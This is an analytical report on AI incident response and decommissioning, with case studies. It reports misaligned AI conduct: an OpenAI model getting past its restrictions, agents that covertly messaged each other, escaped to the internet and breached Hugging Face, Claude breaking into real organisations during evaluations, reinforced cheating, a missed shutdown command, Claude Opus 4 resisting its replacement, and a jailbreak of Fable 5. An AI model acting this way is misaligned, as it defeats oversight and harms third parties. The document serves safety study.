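Some systems never pass the tests for restoration. In the furniture shop's other ending, the refund agent's second repair failed, and the operations director withdrew the agent permanently. An operator in that position has several options short of permanent withdrawal, and their names are easy to confuse. A company can "recall" software just by updating it, and customers can keep using a model that its developer has "retired".

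### Pauses, recalls and retirements

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines a withdrawal as a measure to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall applies to a system that organisations already have, and aims to get it back, take it out of service or disable it.

The Act's rule on corrective action, in the European Commission's *Article 20*, requires providers of high-risk systems to act immediately once they have reason to think that a system breaks the Act. They must bring the system into line with the Act, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. A provider can disable a system and enable it again after a repair, so the rule does not require permanent decommissioning. It applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

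The Act defines both measures by their aims, so a provider could truthfully report a recall while a forgotten copy still answers customers. "Decommissioned" is stricter because the operator must have removed the system's access.

| Measure | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Operation, for now | The permits, the staff and the plan to return |
| Withdrawal (EU) | Supply to new customers | Use by existing customers |
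| Recall (EU) | Use by existing customers | The provider's own copies |
| Retirement of a model version | The developer's normal service for that version | Products that switch to another model; the stored weights |
| Deletion of weights | Any further use of the deleted copies | Copies that other people hold |
| Decommissioning | All use of the system, and its access | Records and evidence |

The Australian Government's technical standard for AI makes a similar distinction. Its *Decommission* page applies the term to the entire production system and treats retiring a model as a separate activity. When a supplier retires a model, the operator usually keeps its product and replaces the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page advises Claude customers to move to the recommended replacement as soon as possible. The changed product then needs a new approval.

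NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary framework that NIST is now revising, also distinguishes switching a system off from decommissioning it. NIST asks organisations to assign responsibility for superseding, disengaging or deactivating a system whose results do not fit its intended use (Manage 2.4), and to have procedures for decommissioning systems without increasing risk (Govern 1.7). It includes decommissioning in the monitoring plan for deployed systems, so an organisation should have the procedure before it needs it. The framework gives no test for choosing between a temporary stop and a permanent one.

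### Four grounds for ending a system

Four grounds, synthesized for this report, could each justify decommissioning a system. The weakest is failure to find the cause, because a system can sometimes return with reduced permissions while its fault remains unexplained. When the cause is unknown, the operator should decommission the system only if the restricted version would be useless or the possible harm is too serious to risk.

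Repeated failure of repairs is better evidence, but a team needs to decide how many failures to allow. Suppose a working refund agent would be worth £20,000 to the shop over its remaining life, and each attempt at a repair costs £3,000. If the engineers began with no idea of their chances and have failed *k* times, a standard estimate called Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next attempt works at

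1/(*k* + 2).

Another attempt is worthwhile while its expected value, £20,000/(*k* + 2), is more than its £3,000 cost, where *k* is the number of failed attempts so far. After four failures, the chance of success is one in six, so the expected value is about £3,333 and another attempt is just worthwhile. After five, the chance is one in seven and the expected value is about £2,857, so the shop should stop.

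The formula assumes that engineers learn nothing about the cause from a failed attempt. The shop's engineers gave up after two failed attempts because the mixed notes in the agent's memory would have made further attempts fail too.

The remaining risk can also exceed the benefit, even if the fault has become rare. An average wrong refund cost the shop £65. If the agent handles 500 refund conversations a day and saves £100 a day in staff time, it saves more than it loses only if fewer than about 1 conversation in 325 ends in a wrong refund. NIST's test is instead whether the remaining risk stays within the organisation's tolerance. A system that exceeds it should be decommissioned even if it is profitable. NIST also asks organisations to consider alternatives that do not use AI, such as a clerk with a list of orders.

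Finally, an operator may lose the ability to supervise a system that appears to work. The only engineer who understands it might leave, or the company that supplies its monitoring might close. If the operator cannot find a replacement, a month without alerts would not be evidence that the system is working properly.

### Why the decision needs more evidence than containment

The rule that justified holding refunds at a probability of about 9%, *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*), gives a much higher threshold for ending the agent. Let *p* now be the probability that the next repair will fail. Decommissioning saves the £3,000 cost of that repair if it would have failed, and gives up £17,000 (the agent's value less the repair) if it would have worked. The shop should therefore end the agent only when

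*p* > 17,000/(17,000 + 3,000) = 85%.

Containment has already stopped the harm by then, so decommissioning prevents little more, while a mistaken decision may be impossible to undo.

There is also time to consult someone senior, since the incident lead may not know which contracts depend on the agent or what a replacement would cost. NIST gives executive leadership responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. Someone outside the repair team should check the evidence first, because engineers may want to try another repair and the finance department may want to stop funding repairs.

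A high threshold is also dangerous because managers can avoid the decision by leaving a system contained for years, with live accounts and stored customer data that an attacker could use. A review date, perhaps 90 days after containment, would make management choose between paying for a repair and decommissioning the system. Unreliable containment makes waiting riskier, which raises *L* and lowers the threshold.

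### Closing a system down

The table lists the work in a sensible order for a system that responders have already contained. It is a synthesis that draws on the Australian standard.

| Step | What the team does | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Move dependent users | Gives them a date, a reason and an alternative | A program that uses the system without anyone's knowledge |
| Revoke credentials | Cancels every key, token and account | A key that another system shares |
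| Stop scheduled tasks | Deletes timers, queued jobs and automatic restarts | A job that runs once a quarter |
| Keep records and evidence | Copies logs, versions and decisions to separate storage | Memory that exists only while the agent runs |
| Remove copies and integrations | Shuts down test versions, plug-ins and cloud services | A copy on a customer's server |
| Confirm that nothing runs | Searches for live copies and watches for rejected logins | Activity on a network that it does not monitor |

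The Australian Government's *Statement 40* requires public agencies to state which parts they will shut down or reuse, and to analyse who depends on the system. *Statement 41* requires them to preserve compliance records, wipe servers and end cloud services so that no data remains. An addendum for agents, also titled *Decommission*, adds each agent's processes, memory, tools and logs. To comply, an agency has to copy the records before it wipes servers or ends cloud services.

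Another reason to revoke credentials early is that an agent that reads staff email could learn of its own shutdown. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its replacement and took harmful actions when it had no other option. An ordinary refund agent is unlikely to behave this way, but revoking its remaining access before the announcement causes almost no disruption if the fallback is ready.

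A lack of network activity is weak evidence that a system is fully shut down unless the team monitors it for longer than the longest gap between scheduled tasks. If a forgotten task runs every three months, a week of monitoring will probably miss it. The team can keep the cancelled credentials on a watch list, so that any copy still trying to log in raises an alert. In the furniture shop, someone should check again after the next quarterly accounts.

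### The end of the Cruise robotaxis

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco and other US cities. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which braked but still hit her. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software mistook the impact for a side collision and tried to pull the vehicle out of traffic while the woman was underneath. The suspension order from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2023) records that the vehicle moved about 20 feet and reached 7 miles an hour.

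The table applies the six states to what followed.

| Date | Event | Nearest state |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2023 | Cruise, already investigating, meets regulators | Declared |
| 24 October 2023 | California suspends the driverless permits | Declared |
| 26 October 2023 | Cruise pauses its driverless fleet | Contained |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise files a recall and tests a software repair under supervision | Recovery candidate |
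| 14 May 2024 | Supervised driving restarts after a longer pause | Recovery candidate |
| 10 December 2024 | GM stops funding the robotaxis | Recovery candidate, with a decision to end it |
| 14 January 2025 | A federal regulator records that no version runs on public roads | Decommissioned |

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits rather than revoking them. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says that the vehicles were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department set no end date, but it gave Cruise steps for applying for reinstatement and let it keep testing with safety drivers. According to the order, Cruise had shown officials a video that ended before the dragging and had not told them that the dragging happened.

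The recall covered 950 units of driverless software. Cruise and GM owned all the vehicles and the remedy was a software update, so nobody had to return a vehicle. Cruise said that with the update, the vehicle would have stayed still on 2 October. Cruise had installed the update on its supervised test fleet and promised to install it on driverless vehicles before they returned to service.

Cruise also estimated that such a collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, ruling out even the higher rate, once every 10 million miles, would take about 30 million miles without such a collision. Cruise had driven a little over 5 million driverless miles in total, so it had to rely on simulation and past driving data.

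Cruise returned gradually, starting in April 2024 with people driving the cars to make maps and then moving to autonomous driving with a safety driver at the wheel. Cruise (2024) called this stage a critical validation phase before driverless service. Driverless rides were not yet available, according to its *Services* page, so the service never reached the "restored" state.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers a different fault, unexpected braking, in 1,194 vehicles. Cruise disagreed with the regulator's conclusion but filed the recall to settle an investigation, after it had already replaced the software. A recall under US vehicle law can therefore document a finished repair rather than take a product out of use.

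GM (2024) gave commercial reasons for the closure: the time and money needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Mathews (2024) reported that the decision came as a surprise because GM executives had said for over a year that the robotaxis would return.

Cruise's legal penalties came to less than one day of that expected saving. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) over incomplete crash reports. It paid another $500,000 after admitting that it had filed a false report, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The 13 months without driverless service after the collision probably hurt the business more than the penalties did, but GM did not give the collision as a reason for the closure. The closure is therefore not evidence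 that the repair had failed.

It also left open whether Cruise vehicles took enough care around pedestrians in general. NHTSA had been investigating this, but the recall dealt only with what the vehicles did after a collision. NHTSA closed the investigation because of the recall and because Cruise had ceased operations, but kept the right to act again if circumstances changed (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

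GM (2025) said that it would build technology from the closed Cruise taxi service into Super Cruise, its driver-assistance system, and GM later included Cruise's technology and validation methods in its plans for "eyes-off" driving in 2028. Engineers who reuse this technology need to know about the old collision fault and its repair, but they might never look for them if the record listed only "commercial reasons" for the closure.

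### Should the weights be kept?

When an operator rents a model, only the developer can keep or delete the weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model that it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its current customer page repeats the promise. Anthropic also promised a report on each retired model, including an interview in which staff record the model's stated preferences. Its reasons include research, users' attachment to particular models, the risk that models will resist shutdown and, most speculatively, the models' own welfare.

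Anthropic can also retire a model without ending access to it. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and to developers on request. By the definition used here, Claude Opus 3 is retired but not decommissioned. Anthropic has not promised to keep every model available, because serving costs rise with the number of models.

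Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other laboratories. This is one commentator's view from late 2025, so it is weak evidence about what other companies promise now.

Stored weights can help an investigation long after a service has closed, because studying a rare fault may take thousands of new runs, which old logs cannot supply. Investigators also need the operator's prompt, memory, settings and tools, which the developer's promise to preserve the weights does not cover.

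The drawback of keeping the weights is that someone can steal them or put them back into use without the original safeguards. If the chance of theft were 1% a year, it would reach about 18% over 20 years, compared with 2% over two. Storing the weights offline and requiring two people to approve each access would lower the risk. As written, Anthropic's promise has no exception for models it withdraws because they are dangerous, so Anthropic would have to protect the most hazardous weights for as long as the harmless ones.

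Deletion should be a separate decision from decommissioning, with its own evidence and approver. Most models are better kept in secure storage while an investigation or legal claim remains open. The case for deletion is strongest when the weights could help someone cause mass harm and investigators no longer need them.

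## How well do the states fit the incidents of 2025 and 2026?

None of the companies in these incidents used the six states, so the state at each date is inferred from what OpenAI and Anthropic published about what happened and when. A "first signal" here means something that a person or a monitor noticed at the time. Earlier traces that investigators later found in the logs don't count, because nobody could have responded to them.

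Most of the dates come from the companies themselves, and some accounts changed after publication. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes several corrections and argues that a correction is a failure only if the company makes it silently.

Only the first two cases involved products in public use. The others arose mainly in internal use, testing or training, where a company can stop a system without cutting off its customers.

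### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but the automated test results looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of OpenAI's required pre-launch tests measured sycophancy.

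By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night its engineers changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday they began moving everyone back to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) dates OpenAI's public statement to 29 April, after widespread user complaints.

The new instructions were containment, since the faulty model was still running and behaved better only because of them. The rollback was a repair that also returned the service to normal use, so the system spent almost no time in the "recovery candidate" state. Such a short stay was defensible because the public had already used the earlier version, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and so could not measure how much better that version was.

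The testers' doubts were alerts, and OpenAI considered them before deciding to launch. A record marked "suspected" would not have changed that decision unless an unexplained alert could also delay a release. OpenAI has since promised to block launches on such evidence even when the metrics look good.

### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that a government order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality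 in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration.

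Anthropic and the government therefore disagreed mainly about *L*, the harm that a restriction prevents. Withdrawing Fable 5 prevented almost no harm if attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, but *L* might have been enormous if the method could also unlock abilities that only the new model had. Anthropic's comparison supports the first view, though the company had a strong commercial interest in the result. The government's letter gave no details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government had evidence for the second.

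Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. If the rate were exactly 99%, an attacker who made 300 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and found both very strong. The new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one.

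The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was back by midday on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), after a little over 18 days offline.

For Anthropic, the case skipped the "suspected" state, and the government in effect declared the incident while Anthropic denied there was one. The six-state table does not provide for that. It also lets the service owner approve a return, whereas Anthropic needed the government's consent. The table needs a field naming any outside body that has imposed a restriction or must agree to lift it.

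Two other rules from the six-state model fit better. The two models needed separate records because Mythos 5 returned in part before Fable 5 did. The new classifier stayed in place after Fable 5 returned, so it had become part of that model's approved design. But neither rule would have helped businesses that depended on Fable 5. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* told AI Gateway customers that Vercel did not know if or when access would return, and pointed them to Anthropic's other models.

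### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI paused its model for long tasks while staff were using it in a limited, monitored way. The model's unexpected failures led to new tests. OpenAI gives no dates for the first failure or the pause, and says only that it began bringing the model back several weeks before 20 July 2026.

In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal Slack. The rules of the public contest it was working on asked for entries on GitHub, and the model got past its restrictions to post there. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The pause could stop the model from posting again, but it could not undo the spread of the idea.

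This response follows the six states more closely than the others do. OpenAI stopped the model, wrote tests based on its failures, trained it further, added a monitor and replayed some of the earlier tasks before restoring limited access. The model counts as restored if it had only ever been approved for limited internal use, but it is still a recovery candidate if its access is now narrower than it was before. Teams have to record a model's approved use before an incident, because otherwise they can call any partial return a full one.

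OpenAI rated every misaligned action that the new monitor missed in the replay as low severity. One was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on that machine, and it failed only because it timed out. Under the City of San José's rule for near misses, this would count as a near harm, because no safety measure prevented it. Rating such a command by its result overstates the monitor's performance.

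### The Hugging Face breach, before and after 5 July

OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the same day it found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The agents were taking difficult hacking tests and were meant to work separately, without internet access. But they began leaving one another messages on a shared server that supplied software packages, and later reached the internet.

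OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders of the July response did not recognize the significance of this. In its technical report, OpenAI describes another missed chance on 27 June, when a monitor raised an alert. Responders traced the alert to one of the tests and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

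The server failed under the load late on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Responders took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online on 6 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again by 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

In the six-state model, this incident was "suspected" by late May and "declared" on 5 July. The restart came less than two days after the rebuilt server went live, which left little time for a recovery candidate. Three attempts to reach outside sites had failed on 6 July, but by the earlier formula for clean runs, that result is compatible with a success rate as high as 63%.

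Longer tests of the server might still have missed the problem, because the incident record apparently covered the wrong system. Responders treated the incident as a server break-in and repaired the server. But the model that later drove the attack had trained while the first message board existed. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat and to share data with other agents rose during a training run that contributed to this model, and that training had reinforced the cheating. Part of the cause was therefore in the model. To find it, OpenAI would have had to test the agents on the rebuilt server and check whether they found another route to the same behaviour.

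The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and went to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

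Hugging Face had therefore contained its incident before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. But the agents did not stop, and they spent the next six days attacking OpenAI's research systems. Only the operator of the agents can stop them at the source, because a victim can cut off attacks only on its own network. The companies connected their investigations on 20 July, when they found that both had traced the same stolen credentials.

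OpenAI's monitor raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and created an administrator account. OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds something concerning. Under its 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm, responders would have stopped the tests by 12:33, before any of this happened. But someone would have had to give the alert top priority, and the 27 June case suggests that they might not have.

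Containment then took ten days. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down every workload that used the model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had found later. A record marked "contained" on 23 July would have been wrong for six days, though whoever entered it could have believed it was correct.

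### Pausing and restarting training

After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It has not given the exact start date. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that the largest planned runs were still on hold while smaller ones continued. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

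On 7 August, OpenAI found that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. This gave it a reason to hold back that was separate from the breach, in which Astra was not involved. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large training run restarted on 28 August under new security requirements, but some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

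"Suspected" with a provisional hold fits these runs better than "contained", because they shared a likely cause with the incident but OpenAI had not alleged misbehavior in each of them. A provisional hold is supposed to last hours or days, though, and this one lasted weeks. A company that finds a weakness in its whole training system may need a longer kind of hold, with a named owner and a review date.

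The finding about Astra is even harder to assign to a state, because a model can have a dangerous ability without misusing it. OpenAI also shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before its public release, and Mowshowitz describes it as insufficiently aligned. The six states start from an alert about a deployed system, but refusing to release a model is part of the ordinary approval process. Calling that refusal an incident would make it harder to tell from the record which systems had caused harm.

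OpenAI based tests of Astra on the breach. It gave models the hardest tasks from the hacking test, with chances to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach, tried to attack them in 56% of these tests when it ran without production safeguards, while Astra never tried. How much Astra's result proves depends on the number of tests, by the rule of three.

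### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the start of the review to 23 July. Anthropic stopped all such tests that day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April.

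Anthropic's first step is a clear example of the "suspected" state. It imposed a full stop on the tests while the evidence was still incomplete, and confirmed the incidents a day later. A low threshold made sense because stopping tests is far less disruptive than stopping a public service.

The incidents had gone unnoticed for up to three months. Anthropic found them in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

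One incident was partly contained before anyone at Anthropic recognised the problem. Claude had uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of code, and PyPI's security system removed it after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had run the package, and Claude had used credentials stolen from a security company to reach more of its systems. Removing the package did not invalidate those credentials, so the incident could not count as contained until the company had changed them.

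By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed its hacking tests and most of its reinforcement learning. Some high-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, were still waiting for a manual review, and others were waiting for a better classifier. Several states therefore applied at once, and an engineer could not have told from a single label such as "partly resumed" whether she could use a particular environment.

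Anthropic had already done something similar in April, when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty and reinstated each one only after a repair. Repaired environments also had to be certified again before entering another training run. This is close to having a recovery candidate for each component. The process was weakest at closing false alarms, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings and left faulty environments in training. This supports the earlier suggestion to reread a sample of closed alerts.

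Around the same time, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old job. This is an example of the power to order staff onto a response, with the assignment ending when a condition is met instead of on a set date. Such a condition makes teams less likely to leave work unfinished, but if it is vague, it can keep them from their old jobs indefinitely.

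### The dates side by side

The breach has two rows because OpenAI's first response ended in a relapse. "Unknown" means that no exact or approximate date is available.

| Case | First signal | Recognition | Declaration | Containment | Testing | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Before launch, date unknown | 27 April 2025 | Unknown | 27 to about 29 April | Unknown | About 29 April |
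| Claude Fable 5 | Amazon's report, date unknown | By 12 June 2026, by the government | 12 June, by the government | 12 June | Between 12 and 30 June | 1 July |
| Long-running model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Before its return | Several weeks before 20 July 2026 |
| Hugging Face breach, first response | Late May 2026 | 5 July, as a server break-in | 5 July | 5 July; failed by 8 July | Unknown | 7 July |
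| Hugging Face breach, second response | 19 July 2026 | 20 July | Unknown | 19 to 29 July | Unknown | Unknown for the main model |
| OpenAI's frontier training | 19 July 2026 | After 20 July | Unknown | Two weeks, longer for large runs | August | 28 August for the large run |
| Anthropic's hacking tests | 21 July 2026 | 24 July | Unknown | Tests stopped on 23 July | By 31 August | By 31 August |
| Australian Medicare portal | Unknown | August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

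Declaration has the fewest public dates of any stage. The companies may have recorded declarations privately, but outsiders cannot tell when anyone received emergency powers or how long those powers lasted. These cases therefore provide almost no evidence about whether tying powers to a declaration works.

The incidents provide more evidence about the move from containment back to use. GPT-4o returned to use within about two days of recognition because OpenAI had an earlier version that the public had already used. The first response to the breach was just as fast, but the rebuilt server was new and the agents' behaviour had not changed. A fast return is reasonable when the replacement has a long record under the same conditions, and the six-state table could include this as an explicit condition.

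The order of the states fit the incidents less well. Anthropic stopped its tests before it had confirmed an incident, and OpenAI was still containing copies of its model while it investigated the cause. The GPT-4o rollback completed containment, repair and return in one operation. These cases are compatible with the state model, which allows holds on suspicion and early repair work, but they show that an incident's state is often less informative than the list of restrictions recorded under it.

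### Cases that companies chose to publish

The Hugging Face breach became public because a victim noticed it, and Anthropic looked for its own incidents only after reading about that breach. Anthropic could at first reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Companies that never searched their records would have nothing to publish, so the cases above cannot show how often such incidents happen or how often responders handle them well.

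The companies also choose how to describe their mistakes. OpenAI published two accounts of the breach on 26 August. Its blog post says that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, while its technical report says only that they could have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

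The two accounts also differ on a date. The blog post's timeline lists the rebuilding of the server under 8 July, while the technical report says the rebuilt server came online on 6 July. If 8 July were right, the tests would have resumed before the repair was finished. The technical report gives times to the minute and is probably more reliable, but a two-day difference is enough to change the order of the states.

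Some of the most reassuring claims are counterfactual. OpenAI says that its production safeguards would have prevented the breach, and Anthropic says that its own safeguards would have blocked Claude's actions. Like OpenAI's replay of the attack, both claims rest on hindsight. Outside review helps. METR and Redwood Research carried out a review for OpenAI, and Anthropic planned one with METR.

Hindsight affects the state labels too. Somebody who knows that the agents escaped on 8 July will naturally mark the restart on 7 July as a mistake. A fairer test would give two people the records as they stood on 6 July and ask each which state the incident was in. If they often disagreed, the definitions would need more work. The test should also include small operators, since all the cases here come from two large AI developers with security teams that few businesses could afford.

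### How long before the people affected were told?

OpenAI warned Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found the connection, and told the public a day later. A week had passed since the break-in, but almost all of that delay came from failing to detect the agents' activity. Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and began notifying the affected organisations the following Monday. By 30 July, it had yet to reach one of them.

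The gap was longer in the case of the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place in June 2026 and OpenAI knew about it in August, but the Australian government did not learn of it until 10 September, between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI knew. Whether this delay met legal reporting deadlines is a separate question.

A company may have good reasons to wait briefly before warning another organisation. It may not yet know whose system an agent entered, and a mistaken warning could send the recipient into an expensive emergency. But the harm from waiting falls mainly on the organisation whose system was entered, because it cannot change its passwords or check its records for an intrusion it has not heard about. A fast warning was possible earlier in the Hugging Face case, when OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the package server's software, about a security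 flaw on 6 July, a day after opening the incident.

The six-state table has no place for such notices, but adding one would be easy. It would list each affected party's name, when the operator identified that party and when somebody contacted them. The entry condition for "contained" should also change. If stopping the harm requires another organisation to act, such as by cancelling stolen credentials, the incident should stay "declared" until that organisation confirms it has done so.
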